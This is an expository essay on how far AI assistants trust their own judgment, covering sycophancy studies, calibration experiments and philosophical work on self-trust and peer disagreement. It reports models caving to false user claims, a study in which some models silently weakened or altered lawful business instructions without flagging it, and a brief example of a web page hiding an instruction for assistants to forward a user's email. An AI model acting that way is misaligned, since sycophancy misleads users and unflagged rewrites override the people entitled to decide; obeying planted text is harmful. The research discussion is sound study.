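# Epistemic self-trust in AI assistants: how much weight a model should give its own judgment

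## What does it mean for an AI assistant to trust its own judgment?

Epistemic self-trust is the weight a reasoner gives its own judgment when another source, or its own later check, contradicts it. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text to answer questions, work through problems and hold conversations. A model's answers are often contradicted: a user disputes one, a web page gives a different figure, a calculator returns another number, or the model reworks the problem and gets a new result. A model can give its own judgment so little weight that it abandons correct answers, or so much that it keeps wrong ones.

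Philosophers developed the idea of self-trust with people in mind. In *Self-Trust*, Richard Foley describes intellectual self-trust as confidence in one's ability to gather information, process it and reach accurate judgments from it. Foley's earlier book, *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), raises the question of whom to trust whenever a person's current opinion conflicts with someone else's or with their own at another time. Similar conflicts can arise in a chat, where a user may object to an answer and the model's earlier answers remain on the page. For a language model, though, self-trust doesn't require a feeling of confidence. The term describes how much the model's answers change when they are contradicted, which anyone can test by contradicting them.

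We will use two examples throughout. In the first, a user asks for 17 × 24, the model correctly answers 408, and the user replies that the answer is 418. In the second, a user asks who a country's finance minister is, the model gives a name, and the user replies that someone else now holds the post.

### Caving and stubbornness

If the model switches to 418, it has caved by abandoning a right answer after a challenge. If it had started at 418 and moved to 408 when the user objected, it would have corrected a wrong answer. A model is stubborn when it keeps a wrong answer despite good enough evidence to give it up, such as when it goes on naming the old minister after the user has pasted in the government's announcement of a successor. People make similar errors. The philosopher Alessandra Tanesini distinguishes healthy self-trust from arrogant, timid and servile kinds, and traces each to a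 form of self-esteem. The pattern of error also applies to models, without any need to assume that they have self-esteem.

Whether a change of answer counts as caving or correction depends on which answer was right, and a model can't check that while it is answering. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, therefore judge the change by the support available at the time. Credible evidence is sometimes misleading, and a bare assertion is sometimes true. If a user pastes in a forged but convincing announcement and the model gives up its correct answer about who the minister is, a scorer will record a cave, even though the model may have weighed its evidence well. Factual sycophancy is narrower than caving because it means moving toward a user's false belief by more than the user's statement justifies.

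One reason not to maximise a model's resistance to users is that a low rate of giving in can come from either good judgment or a general unwillingness to change answers, and the rate alone does not distinguish the two. Shapira and colleagues gave several models suggested answers that contradicted the models' own, including on some questions the models had first got wrong. Claude Opus 5 accepted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted it 78% of the time, which makes Opus 5's judgment look much sounder. But when the prompt attributed the suggestion to a source it described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Sonnet 5 accepted it 98% of the time and Opus 5 only 27%, even though some of those suggestions were corrections Opus 5 needed.

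### Where a model's judgment comes from

Training adjusts a model's billions of numerical parameters, and whatever the model can answer from these alone is its stored knowledge, or parametric knowledge. This knowledge ends at the training cutoff, the date when the training text ends. The minister's name is part of this stored knowledge. If the minister resigns after that date, the parameters don't change, and the model will give the old name as fluently as before.

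Reasoning in the reply, unlike simple recall, gives a model grounds for its answer that it did not have when it began. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, a model can write out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them to get 408, building each line on the text already written. Some models do much of this reasoning in a hidden passage before the visible reply, with the same effect.

A model's earlier answers are part of its context, the text it reads when it answers, and it has no other memory of giving them. It may not have written them at all. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, developers who build on a model can supply "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. So an earlier answer deserves only as much weight as the reasoning behind it, and the assistant's name on it adds very little. Models give their own answers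 more weight than this. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports tests on six models in which confidence was up to 26% higher for a model's own answer than for the identical answer from a user.

A model receives all outside information through the same context. Users usually don't explain how they know what they say. A document may carry a date and a publisher. A tool result is the output of a program the model has called, such as a calculator or a web search. How much weight each deserves depends on the question. A calculator's answer to 17 × 24 is almost certainly right, but a calculator can't help with a question about the minister. A user who works in the ministry is an excellent source on the minister but an ordinary one on multiplication.

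### Confidence and the same model failing both ways

How firmly a model should hold an answer depends first on how likely the answer was to be right before anyone objected. Confidence is the probability a model gives its answer. Researchers read it from the model's output probabilities, the numbers from which it picks each next word, or they ask the model to state a percentage. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers a well-calibrated model holds at 80%, 80% are right. (Current models are too sure on hard tests and not sure enough on easy ones, as Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*.)

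Discrimination is how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its calibration. Suppose a model answers 75% of questions correctly and reports 75% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. When users object, its confidence scores can't help it decide which answers to defend, so any fixed policy of holding firm or giving way will often be wrong.

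*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) used a model's confidence to show that it sometimes trusted its own judgment too much and sometimes too little. The experimenters asked Google's Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, and recorded its confidence. A second message told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had picked one of the options, and asked for a final answer. The experimenters had made up both the other model and its advice. In some runs Gemma could see its first answer, and in others the experimenters had replaced it with "xx".

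With its first answer hidden, the model gave far too much weight to disagreement. Advice against its choice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it would have moved an ideal reasoner's, while advice in favour moved it by roughly the right amount. The overreaction was clearest when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, which on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss and should change nothing. The model still switched more often than not whenever its confidence in its first choice was below about 77%. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, so switching on such advice discards many correct answers.

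Showing the model its own answer had the opposite effect. When the advice was blank, the model never changed a visible answer, and its confidence was on average 0.21 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) than its first estimate justified, even though it had no new information. Opposing advice changed its answer 85% of the time when the answer was hidden and 39% of the time when it was visible. Opposing advice with a visible answer is the condition closest to an ordinary chat. In that condition, the effects of the objection and the visible answer partly offset each other, and the model was slightly overconfident.

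Kumaran and colleagues counted changes of answer whether or not the first answer was right, so their figures show the tendencies behind caving and stubbornness but not how often either occurred. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, also showed both tendencies. Making Gemma hold its answers more firmly would have helped in the hidden condition and done harm in the visible one. The experiment therefore rules out the idea that each model sits somewhere on a scale from timid to headstrong and needs only a push towards the middle.

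### Why self-trust has to vary by question

An objection can be evidence about the question itself or higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether one's reasoning was sound. Foley compares disagreement with other people to empirical findings about the mistakes people in general make, since both give a person some reason to doubt how well their own mind has worked. The user's message "It's 418" is mainly evidence that the model may have miscalculated, since the product of the two numbers does not change.

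The model can easily check this by another method, since 17 × 25 is 425, and subtracting 17 leaves 408. It can also test the user's answer. Because 24 is a multiple of 3, the product must be too. The digits of 408 add up to 12, which is a multiple of 3, but those of 418 add up to 13, which is not. The model may even find where 418 came from, since adding 78 instead of 68 to 340 gives 418. After these checks, the model has better evidence than the user's bare assertion, which should now count for almost nothing. The model should end up about as confident as before, or more so.

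Rechecking also works for a model's own mistakes, though imperfectly. In a further test, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task they chose because the model reliably got it right, and then swapped its first answer for the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time but its real answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was plainly doing more than copying the answer it saw. It still kept the planted error about one time in four, even though the question takes a single step to check.

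None of this helps with the minister. The model can ask itself the question ten more times and get the same name each time, because every attempt draws on the same parameters. The agreement shows that the memory is firm, but the memory could still be out of date. Suppose that finance ministers in this country last four years on average and that a year has passed since the training cutoff. Before considering anything the user says, the chance that the post has changed hands is between one in five and one in four. A user who reports a change is therefore describing a fairly common event that the model could not have seen, even if its reasoning is sound.

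If the user dates the change to two years before the cutoff, the training text should have mentioned it often, so the stored name regains much of its weight. If there has been an election since the cutoff, the stored name deserves even less weight. An assistant with a search tool should use it, because a current government page is more reliable than the assistant's memory or the user's. A single setting for self-trust, high or low, would get one of these two cases wrong. If it were high enough for the assistant to dismiss 418 without checking, the assistant would also dismiss the new minister.

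### Authority to instruct and weight as evidence

Users tell assistants what to do as well as what is so, often in one breath. Take a user who writes, "It's 418. Put 418 in the invoice." The second sentence is an instruction, and the user has authority to give it, meaning the standing to decide what the assistant does. The first sentence is a claim, and what matters there is its evidential weight, or how far it should move the model's answer to the question. A user can have a great deal of say over an invoice without having any over what 17 × 24 comes to. (Whether the assistant should write the figure, and what it should tell the user if it does, is a separate problem about honesty and conduct.)

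Authority and reliability are just as clearly separate for other sources. OpenAI ranks instructions in a chain of command that puts the company's own rules above developers and developers above users, and gives no authority by default to tool outputs, quoted text or the model's own earlier messages. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that an October 2026 revision kept an updated version of that chain. Yet a tool output is often the best evidence in the conversation. If a search for the minister returns a government page listing the cabinet, and somebody has hidden a line in the page telling AI assistants to forward the user's email, the assistant should believe the list and ignore the order. It should also believe a developer's message giving the current minister's name, because developers usually have reason to keep such details up to date,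 not because they outrank users.

Mixing up the two can also make a model look more self-trusting than it is. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 lawful business instructions, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often a model weakened or altered the instruction without flagging the change. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 42.8% of the prompts and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. In these cases the model replaced the user's judgment with its own, but agreed payment terms are not true or false, and a model that rewrites them may still give in immediately when a user insists on 418. When a rewrite does rest on a factual belief, such as that a clause is unenforceable, the model can state the belief beside the draft and leave the decision to the person entitled to make it.

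Values fall outside the subject for a related reason. Whether a model should keep refusing a harmful request under pressure, or accept its developer's changes to its aims, depends on what it ought to do and who ought to control it. A model could judge its own factual reliability very well and still get those questions badly wrong. Foley draws a similar boundary by asking what self-trust is appropriate for someone whose goal is to have accurate and comprehensive beliefs, leaving practical goals aside. An assistant needs its beliefs to be comprehensive as well as accurate, because if it responded to every challenge by calling the matter uncertain, it would hold few false beliefs but be no help to a user who wanted to know what 17 × 24 is.

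## Can trust in one's own judgment be reasonable without independent proof?

Someone who doubts their answer to 17 × 24 can work it out again, but the second attempt relies on the same grasp of arithmetic as the first. If they use a calculator, they rely on their eyes to read the display and on their memory that calculators work. Philosophers generally agree that people cannot prove their own judgment reliable without using it, but many think it is still reasonable to trust it. They disagree about what makes this trust reasonable and whether people who trust their own judgment must also trust other people's.

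### Why every check is circular

*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) works through the problem for sense perception. The simplest way to show that the senses are reliable is to cite their track record, but checking that record requires using the senses. Suppose that 97% of a large sample of beliefs formed by looking and listening were true. Somebody had to look or listen again to find out which ones. If one person reports a goldfinch outside the window, another person who looks to confirm it is also relying on eyesight, and so is anyone who checks a photograph. Successful predictions don't avoid the problem, because people use their senses to find out whether the predictions came true.

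Alston called this epistemic circularity. In an ordinary circular argument, the conclusion is one of the premises. Here the premises never mention the reliability of the senses, but nobody could collect them without relying on the senses. Alston thought that memory, introspection and reasoning were probably in the same position, though he did not claim to have ruled out every possible independent proof. Zagzebski's argument in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth* (2013) requires only the weaker claim that a person can check memory against perception, and perception against what other people report, but cannot test all their faculties together from outside them.

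Alston argued that the circle does less harm than it seems to. If people may reasonably believe what they seem to see unless they have good reason to doubt it, they can believe in the goldfinch without first establishing that eyesight is reliable. Many such beliefs together can then support the conclusion that it is. If a critic insists on a reason to trust eyesight first, Alston replies that people would next need a reason to trust the combination of eyesight and that first reason, and so on without end. Since the demand has to stop somewhere, he thinks people may as well trust eyesight without a prior reason.

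The circle still has drawbacks. A track record cannot persuade anyone who truly doubts the senses, since that person would doubt the record as well. The circle also prevents what Alston called full reflective justification, which would mean showing that every premise used at every stage was itself justified. The attempt soon comes back to the claim it was meant to support. Alston's defence is also conditional. The circle does not stop a track record from supporting eyesight if people are already entitled to believe their eyes, but the argument does not establish that they are.

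Zagzebski adds that a circular test is better than no test, because many beliefs fail it. This suggests judging a circular test by whether it could have failed. For example, redoing a sum by a different method can expose a mistake, but recalling a name a second time rarely does.

### Surviving one's own criticism

Foley accepts that nobody can defend their own faculties without assuming what they set out to show. Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, reconstructs the case for trusting them anyway. People have to use their own faculties to have any beliefs at all, and nobody can have a duty to avoid the unavoidable, so using them is at least permissible. A person should then examine their opinions and methods and correct whatever they find wrong. If the results hold up, the person has done everything anyone could do, and their beliefs are rational. Foley requires opinions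 and methods that can withstand a person's "most severe critical scrutiny" (quoted in First Things' *Irrationality and Intellectual Flaws*).

Beliefs can pass this test and still be false. Philosophers often imagine a brain that scientists keep alive in a vat and feed false experiences. Its beliefs might survive every criticism it could make of them and still be almost entirely wrong. Foley accepts this result because, on his account, being rational does not guarantee being right.

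Fricker agrees that self-trust is permissible because it is unavoidable, but thinks Foley is too optimistic about what reflection will reveal. Foley discusses studies in which people made systematic errors of inference, and concludes that people can and must learn to do better. Fricker objects that honest reflection might instead give a person good reason to doubt their methods. She also finds Foley's account of the starting point thin. If people cannot help relying on their memory, they do nothing wrong by doing so, but that is no evidence that their memory is reliable.

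The argument from unavoidability also doesn't settle how firmly to hold a particular answer. People cannot avoid relying on memory and reasoning in general, but they can easily avoid insisting on an answer. They can say "I make it 408, but let me check" or "she was the minister last year". How firmly they should hold an answer depends on how good their judgment is on that kind of question, and there can be ordinary evidence of that.

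### From trust in oneself to trust in others

Other people's opinions are part of that evidence. According to Fricker, Foley, Zagzebski and the philosopher Keith Lehrer have all argued that people who trust themselves must, to be consistent, trust others as well. Foley's version runs roughly as follows:

1. A person trusts their own faculties, although they cannot defend them without begging the question.
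2. By using those faculties, the person learns that other people have similar ones, and that everyone picks up many beliefs from the same kinds of source, such as parents and teachers.
3. If these faculties and sources make the person reliable, they should make other people reliable too.
4. It would therefore be inconsistent for the person to trust their own opinions and give other people's no credit.

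Foley concludes that people should presume anyone's opinion to be credible, even a stranger's, unless they have strong evidence against the opinion or evidence that the person who holds it is unreliable on the subject. Someone who has carefully worked out that 17 × 24 is 408 can therefore reject a stranger's answer of 418 without abandoning the presumption.

Zagzebski doubts the part of the argument about shared sources. A reliable person may have gotten 90% of their beliefs from an unreliable group, because the group's members may have passed on only their better beliefs. Her own argument rests on shared faculties. She imagines someone who gives no weight to anyone else's beliefs. This person discovers by observation and reasoning, much as they discover that grass grows, that certain people are usually right about certain things. They may then rely on those people, and they should if they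 want the truth and have no reason to hold back.

So far this person trusts others only on evidence. But they had to trust themselves before they had any evidence of their own reliability, because they needed that trust to gather the evidence. They trusted themselves because they were being conscientious, which for Zagzebski means forming beliefs out of a governing concern for truth. Other people can be just as conscientious and have similar abilities. Zagzebski concludes that consistency requires trusting them equally, and that someone who refuses must value their own faculties more than the truth. Disagreement then becomes a conflict within self-trust, since the reasons for trusting the other person are the same as the reasons for trusting oneself.

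This argument depends heavily on conscientiousness. It is the first issue that *Conscientiousness and Other Problems* (Alex, Joly Chock and colleagues, 2018) takes up in a published exchange with Zagzebski about her book *Epistemic Authority*. Alston's paper already describes a difficulty, which is that people can do their best by their own lights and still form beliefs unreliably, for instance if conditions are abnormal and they cannot know it. Two equally careful people may therefore deserve very different amounts of trust on the same question.

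Fricker considers two versions of the argument from self-trust to trust in others, and rejects the step. The first version begins with a person's belief that they are reliable. If certain features explain that reliability, anyone else with those features is probably reliable too. Fricker accepts this principle but denies that being human is enough to qualify. Ordinary human faculties make people reliable about mundane matters, such as whether there is a table in front of them. On questions worth asking, reliability depends much more on training, care and access to the facts. Trust in others often doesn't depend on similarity, either. A patient can have good reason to trust a doctor who went to an excellent medical school, even if the patient has no skill at diagnosis and nothing relevant in common with the doctor.

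The other version requires no belief about reliability. On this version, people who trust their own faculties should trust similar faculties in others, because they should treat like cases alike. Fricker replies that people have no choice about relying on themselves but usually can choose whether to rely on others. Someone who flees a predator across a rotten bridge because there is no other way out can consistently refuse to cross a similar bridge later, when nothing is chasing them.

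People may also feel that they owe others equal respect. Fricker argues that this gives them a reason to listen, reconsider and look into the other person's credentials, but does not make the other person's claim any more likely to be true.

These objections are strongest against the claim Fricker attributes to Foley, that a stranger's word is enough for full belief. She notes that some of his statements also fit a weaker claim, that another person's belief is only some evidence. Much of the weaker claim can survive the objections, because most people who volunteer the name of a finance minister probably have some grounds for it. But that is because of how people learn such things, as Fricker would expect, and consistency with one's own self-trust adds little. The rule she defends is that people should accept an expert's word when they have no firm view, and should give up a firm view when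 they have evidence that the other person is more expert. This rule gives little guidance when the other person is an equal. For those cases, some philosophers defend the equal weight view, which holds that an equal's opinion should count as much as one's own.

### Relying on one's faculties and trusting oneself

Foley, Zagzebski and Fricker treat self-trust mainly as relying on one's faculties. Fricker defines relying on a fact as accepting it and acting in a way that will turn out well only if it is true. A driver who passes the last petrol station relies on having enough petrol. Similarly, someone who answers from memory relies on their memory being accurate. They may be disappointed if their memory fails, but it would be odd to resent it.

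The philosopher Katherine Dormandy argues that people can trust themselves as they trust a friend, which involves more than relying on a shelf to hold books. We trust a friend to help because the friend cares about us or about what we need. We also hold the friend to certain standards and may feel betrayed if they don't make a proper effort. Dormandy thinks self-trust can have both features. Someone facing an important decision can count on themselves to research it properly because they care about getting it right, and can reproach themselves if they are careless.

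This account is useful because people have to manage their own faculties, deciding where to look, which claims to check, and whether to get glasses. Dormandy points out that both Foley and Zagzebski depend on this management to keep self-trust from turning into dogmatism, since reflection and conscientiousness are things a person does with their faculties. She also argues, drawing on how trust works between people, that those who trust themselves in the richer sense are more likely to gain knowledge than those who merely rely on themselves, such as a child who does the least homework he can get away with. Someone who cares about an answer will plausibly check it more carefully, but caring alone could explain that result, whether or not it amounts to trust.

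*Virtuous and Vicious Intellectual Self-Trust* (Tanesini, 2019) describes self-trust as reliance on one's faculties combined with confidence in one's willpower and a tendency to feel certain when an answer is good enough. Its example is a traveller who believes their memory of packing a passport but cannot stop checking the bag. The traveller relies on their memory without fully trusting themselves.

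Feelings of certainty also help people decide when to stop weighing evidence. If that decision always took further deliberation, they would never finish. Tanesini argues that people often stop because an answer feels right. The feeling carries some information, since claims that many people repeat are somewhat more likely to be true, and repetition makes them familiar and easier to process. But changing the font size can also make a claim easier to process, and so make it feel truer.

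### Confident, arrogant, timid and servile self-trust

Tanesini calls the healthy form of self-trust confident optimism. People who have it rely on their abilities and keep their views when they are sure of them, but they sometimes feel doubt and treat it as a reason to improve. Arrogant people take criticism as an insult and would rather have the last word than find out the truth. Timid people expect to fail and never feel they have enough evidence to make up their minds. Servile people also doubt themselves, but they look to others for answers and agree with those they want to please.

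In Tanesini's account, confident optimists feel secure about their own worth, while arrogant people build up a high opinion of themselves to cover an underlying insecurity. Psychologists have found that people with this hidden insecurity prefer to compare themselves with low achievers, and sometimes avoid preparing for a hard task so that they can blame failure on lack of effort. People who are aware of their low opinion of themselves tend to compare themselves with those they think are better, and put their successes down to luck. Both patterns make people's views of their own ability less accurate over time. The psychological evidence has weaknesses because researchers infer hidden self-esteem from signs such as how much people like the first letter of their name, and Tanesini acknowledges that these measures agree poorly with one another.

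Her account also reveals a gap in Foley's test. An arrogant person could criticize their own opinions in a way they consider severe and find nothing wrong with any of them. Self-criticism supports self-trust only if it is good at finding mistakes, and the person's own satisfaction with the result is poor evidence that it is.

A servile model would give in when a user objects, while an arrogant one would stubbornly keep its answer. Timidity is harder to detect in a test, because a model that never commits to an answer has none to give up when a user objects.

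### What carries over to a model

Alston, Foley and Zagzebski wrote about people, so applying their arguments to language models requires inference. Circularity is probably less of a problem for a model, because researchers can test it on thousands of questions whose answers they already know, without relying on the model's judgment. The researchers still rely on their own judgment, as a teacher does when marking a pupil's exam. Alston's circularity problem applies to that judgment, because it concerns human faculties as a whole, which have no outside check.

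A model's score has to come from questions like the one at hand. Alston noted a similar difficulty for people. The belief that there is a tree nearby is both a belief about a tree and a belief about one's physical surroundings, and people may be more reliable about one class of belief than the other. If a model gets 98% of two-digit multiplications right but only 60% of questions about who currently holds an office, a test with equal numbers of each would give it 79%. A model that relied on that figure would be too ready to give up its answer to a multiplication and too slow to give up its answer about an officeholder.

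Nobody today can score a model's answer about why a war began or what a country's economy will look like in 2040, because nobody knows the right answer. People can judge whether the reasoning seems sound, but they then rely on their own judgment, which has no outside check either. They can ask a second model, but if it was trained on much the same text, it may make the same mistakes. The model's record on similar questions is still some evidence, though somebody has to judge whether the questions are similar enough.

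Foley's test can still help a model if the criticism is severe enough. For instance, a model that takes its training cutoff into account has reason to qualify the minister's name before any user objects. A model can also manage its faculties, since it can choose to rework a sum or run a search. Dormandy's account would require it to care about being right, and its answers alone cannot show whether it does.

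The argument from similarity is weaker between a model and a person than between two people. A model learned mostly from text, while a user can see, has a job and may have read this morning's news, so the two are likely to make different kinds of mistakes. Zagzebski's objection applies here too, even if Foley's point about shared sources seems to fit better because a model gets most of what it knows from human writing. People write down and publish only a selection of what they believe. A model could be accurate because it learned from good reference books, and its accuracy would then be little evidence of the reliability of the particular user who tells it the answer is 418.

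A model should still listen to users, but to decide how much to trust them, it needs the kind of evidence Fricker recommends, such as whether the user works in the ministry or has shown how they reached their figure. Zagzebski's argument applies much better to two copies of the same model. They have the same abilities and history, so consistency would require each to trust the other as much as itself. But their agreement on the minister's name, like one model's agreement with itself, would add almost no evidence that the name is right.

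## What should a reasoner do when an equal disagrees?

Five friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly after adding a 20% tip. Two of them, Ana and Ben, do the sum in their heads. Ana gets $43 a share and Ben gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they have disagreed, each has been right about equally often. Tonight neither is tired, neither has drunk more wine than the other, and neither feels unusually sure or unsure. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, uses a case like this to argue that Ana should become much less confident in $43 and probably treat the two figures as about equally likely.

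If Ana and Ben are each right 99% of the time and they disagree, one of them has made a rare mistake, and their records give Ana no reason to think it was Ben.

Ana and Ben are epistemic peers, meaning they are about equally likely to be right on the question they dispute. A difference in expertise or information would settle most disagreements, so philosophers study peers, who have no such difference, to ask whether people may favour their own judgment. Barker (2020) links this question to self-trust, arguing that any principle that requires people to revise a disputed belief also requires them to stop relying, in that instance, on whatever practice produced it.

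### The equal weight view

On the equal weight view, a peer's opinion should count as much as one's own. Richard Feldman, one of its defenders, holds that people should suspend judgment when someone just as sensible and careful has studied the same information and reached the opposite conclusion.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the view by asking what would follow if people could favour their own judgment. Suppose Ana and Ben watch a long series of horse races and write down who they think won each one. They start out believing they are equally good judges, and nobody tells them the official results. If Ana were entitled to be 70% confident that she is right each time they disagree, then after 100 disagreements she would expect to have been right about 70 times, and she would be almost certain that she had the better record. She would have concluded this only by comparing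 her answers with Ben's and siding with herself. Elga thinks this is absurd even if Ana is the better judge, because nothing she has seen shows that she is. The argument works for any figure above 50%, and a similar one rules out giving her own opinion less weight than Ben's.

Elga's full rule also covers people who aren't equals. Ana should now be as confident in her answer as she would have been, before doing the sum, that she would be right if she and Ben disagreed in circumstances like these. If she knows that Ben can't think straight in hot weather, and would have expected to be right in 80% of their hot-weather disagreements, she should be 80% confident when one occurs. The circumstances can also include how sure each of them felt and, if Ben tends to forget to carry, whether the sum involves carrying.

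### Setting the disputed reasoning aside

Ana thinks the share is $43, and Ben disagrees. Christensen thinks this is some evidence that Ben has made a mistake, but just as much evidence that Ana has, so she can't dismiss his answer by assuming that hers is right. Similarly, if two watches of the same make have equally good records and one shows 4:10 while the other shows 4:20, Ana has no reason to trust the first just because it is on her wrist. Foley argues that even a stranger's opinion deserves some credit, but he thinks this credit normally disappears when the stranger disagrees, because the stranger then looks unreliable. He makes an exception for disagreements with people known to be equally well placed, where he recommends suspending judgment.

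Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* states the underlying principle, which he calls Independence. People judging how much weight to give someone else's belief should not rely on the reasoning behind their own initial belief about the same matter. Without a rule like this, an amateur could dismiss any number of experts on the grounds that they all deny something true.

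Independence still lets Ana discount some answers. Suppose Ben says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen thinks that Ana can almost ignore him. She has checked her answer against the total, which is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and Ben is very unlikely to have done the same. She is discounting his answer because his method was probably less reliable, so she doesn't have to assume that her own answer is right. The same applies when a user says that 17 × 24 is 418. A model can check this by noticing that the product must be a multiple of 3, which 418 is not. A user who had made the same check is very unlikely to have settled on 418.

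The principle is less clear about recalculating. Brauer points out in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning* that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" could mean one particular piece of reasoning or any reasoning of that type. If it means the particular piece, Ana can work the bill out again on paper and use the result. If it means the whole type, she would have to disregard the new calculation too, which seems much too strict.

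### Does it matter who reasoned correctly?

Equal weight treats Ana and Ben alike even though at most one of them has the right answer. *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (Kelly, 2006) defended the right-reasons view, on which what each person should believe typically depends on who has judged the evidence correctly. Someone who has judged it correctly may keep their conclusion, and the other person should change theirs. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) explains that Michael Titelbaum's version starts instead from the premise that nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. If misleading evidence suggests that someone's sound reasoning was unsound, they should reject the suggestion and keep their conclusion.

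Kelly later decided that this gave other people too little weight. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly, 2010) describes a mathematician who proves a well-known conjecture, correctly recognises the proof as sound, and shows it to several colleagues, one after another. Each independently says that it is flawed. By the end, the mathematician can't reasonably be as certain as before. So even the first colleague's verdict must count for something. If the mathematician could ignore it completely, they would be just as confident when they went to the second colleague, and could ignore that verdict and every later one too.

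Kelly still thinks it matters who was right to begin with. Suppose two peers study evidence that supports 20% confidence in a hypothesis. One arrives at 20% and the other at 80%. If they average their estimates, both end up at 50%, and they would have done so whatever the evidence supported. In another of Kelly's examples, the evidence supports 30%, but the two peers misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. They meet and settle on 80%. It would be strange if the meeting had made their confidence reasonable, since neither had a good reason for it beforehand.

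Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, holds that what people should believe depends on both the original evidence and the higher-order evidence of how their peers responded to it. A sound proof can outweigh one colleague's doubts, but the doubts of many independent colleagues can outweigh the proof. This view also offers a simple explanation of the $450 case, because the total printed on the bill is overwhelming evidence against Ben's answer.

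Christensen replies that equal weight is only a rule for responding to a peer's opinion, so it can't be expected to correct every earlier mistake. The peers who settled on 80% responded properly to each other, but their belief is still unreasonable because they misread the evidence. The person who correctly started at 20% can reasonably move to 50%, because people should respond to evidence even when it turns out to be misleading.

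Kelly objects to this defence because both peers now have the same evidence and the same 50% confidence, so it seems wrong to call one reasonable and the other not. Christensen answers that their evidence differs in one way, because a person can check their reasoning against someone else's opinion but not against their own. He compares this with a drug trial in which a volunteer may have taken a pill that distorts people's algebra without their noticing. The volunteer should doubt their own algebra, but this gives nobody else a reason to doubt their own.

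Kelly's view is the more natural account of what a body of evidence supports, but it is harder to follow, because each peer will usually think that they were the one who reasoned correctly. Kelly accepts that people can't recognize correct reasoning perfectly, but he thinks they have some ability to do so. In practice, the two views give more similar advice when someone has a sign that they reasoned well, such as having checked the answer twice, because Elga counts such signs among the circumstances of the disagreement. The views differ when both people have the same signs and only one is right. Equal weight then gives the better advice, because neither person can use the instruction that whoever is right should hold firm.

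### Can people treat themselves as instruments?

The comparison with watches assumes that Ana can view her own judgment from the outside. David Enoch argues that she can't treat herself as merely a "truthometer", his term for a device with a certain chance of giving the right answer, because she has to use her own judgment to assess everything, including how often Ben has been right. If she believes that horse A won and Ben says horse B did, then as far as she can tell, Ben has just made a mistake, and she has some reason to think him less reliable than before. Her reason is that horse A won, not that the belief is hers. Enoch concludes that people may give themselves somewhat more weight than a peer unless they have a specific reason not to.

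Christensen had already used a case about two equally good weather forecasters to consider whether seeing a dispute from the inside gives people a reason to favour themselves. Before looking at the data, the forecasters ask who will probably have made the mistake if one of them puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. Each says that both are equally likely to have made it. They also know that each of them will find their own argument convincing. When the disagreement happens, they find their own arguments convincing, as they expected, so this can't change their answer. This seems right, and it weakens Enoch's argument too. He shows that people can't avoid using their own beliefs, but the forecasters do use theirs, including what they know about their records, and those beliefs imply that they are equals.

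### When a belief is very well justified

In *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, Jennifer Lackey (2008) argues that no single rule fits every disagreement. On her view, the effect of a disagreement depends on how much justified confidence a person began with and what they know about their own situation. In the $450 case, Ana's belief that Ben is wrong is extremely well justified. She also knows that she isn't joking, drugged or distracted, but can't be nearly as sure that Ben isn't, so the most likely explanation is that something has gone wrong with him. With $43 and $45, an ordinary slip by either of them would explain the disagreement, so what Ana knows about herself gives her no real advantage.

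In *What should we do when we disagree?*, Lackey (2010) also argues that the rival views have trouble accounting for the number of peers on each side. She says a view that lets people ignore one peer cannot easily explain why they should give way to many, while equal weight can give a single dissenter too much influence even when many other peers agree.

High confidence doesn't always protect a belief, though. Christensen describes a lottery with a million tickets, each printed with three numbers whose sum is the entry. Ana, already almost certain that Ben has lost, adds up the numbers on his ticket, checks the result against the newspaper, and finds that he has. Ben then adds them up himself and says he has won. If Ana can tell that he isn't joking, her confidence should fall a long way, even though it was justified and far higher than it was in the restaurant. Most of it came from the odds,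 which Ben knows as well as she does, and they are equally good at addition. So justified confidence helps in a disagreement mainly when it rests on something the other person probably lacks or has overlooked.

### Separating a belief from the verdict on it

All these views concern which single level of confidence a reasoner should settle on. On level-splitting views, which Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and others defend, a person can rationally hold a belief while also thinking that it is unjustified. Suppose that the volunteer in Christensen's drug trial does the algebra correctly. On these views, the algebra can still justify their answer, even though the chance that they took the pill justifies them in thinking that the answer is unjustified.

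The obvious worry is that the volunteer could then explain away any warning by arguing that their answer is right, so the evidence of a mistake must be misleading. According to Agolli, Lasonen-Aarnio agrees that people who ignore such warnings have a bad disposition, because credible warnings are usually right and people can't normally respond only to the accurate ones. For someone deciding what habits to adopt, Lasonen-Aarnio's position ends up close to the equal weight view, since it also advises them to take a peer's disagreement seriously even if they might be right. Agolli argues, however, that some AI agents might be able to tell accurate warnings from misleading ones well enough to do better than always deferring.

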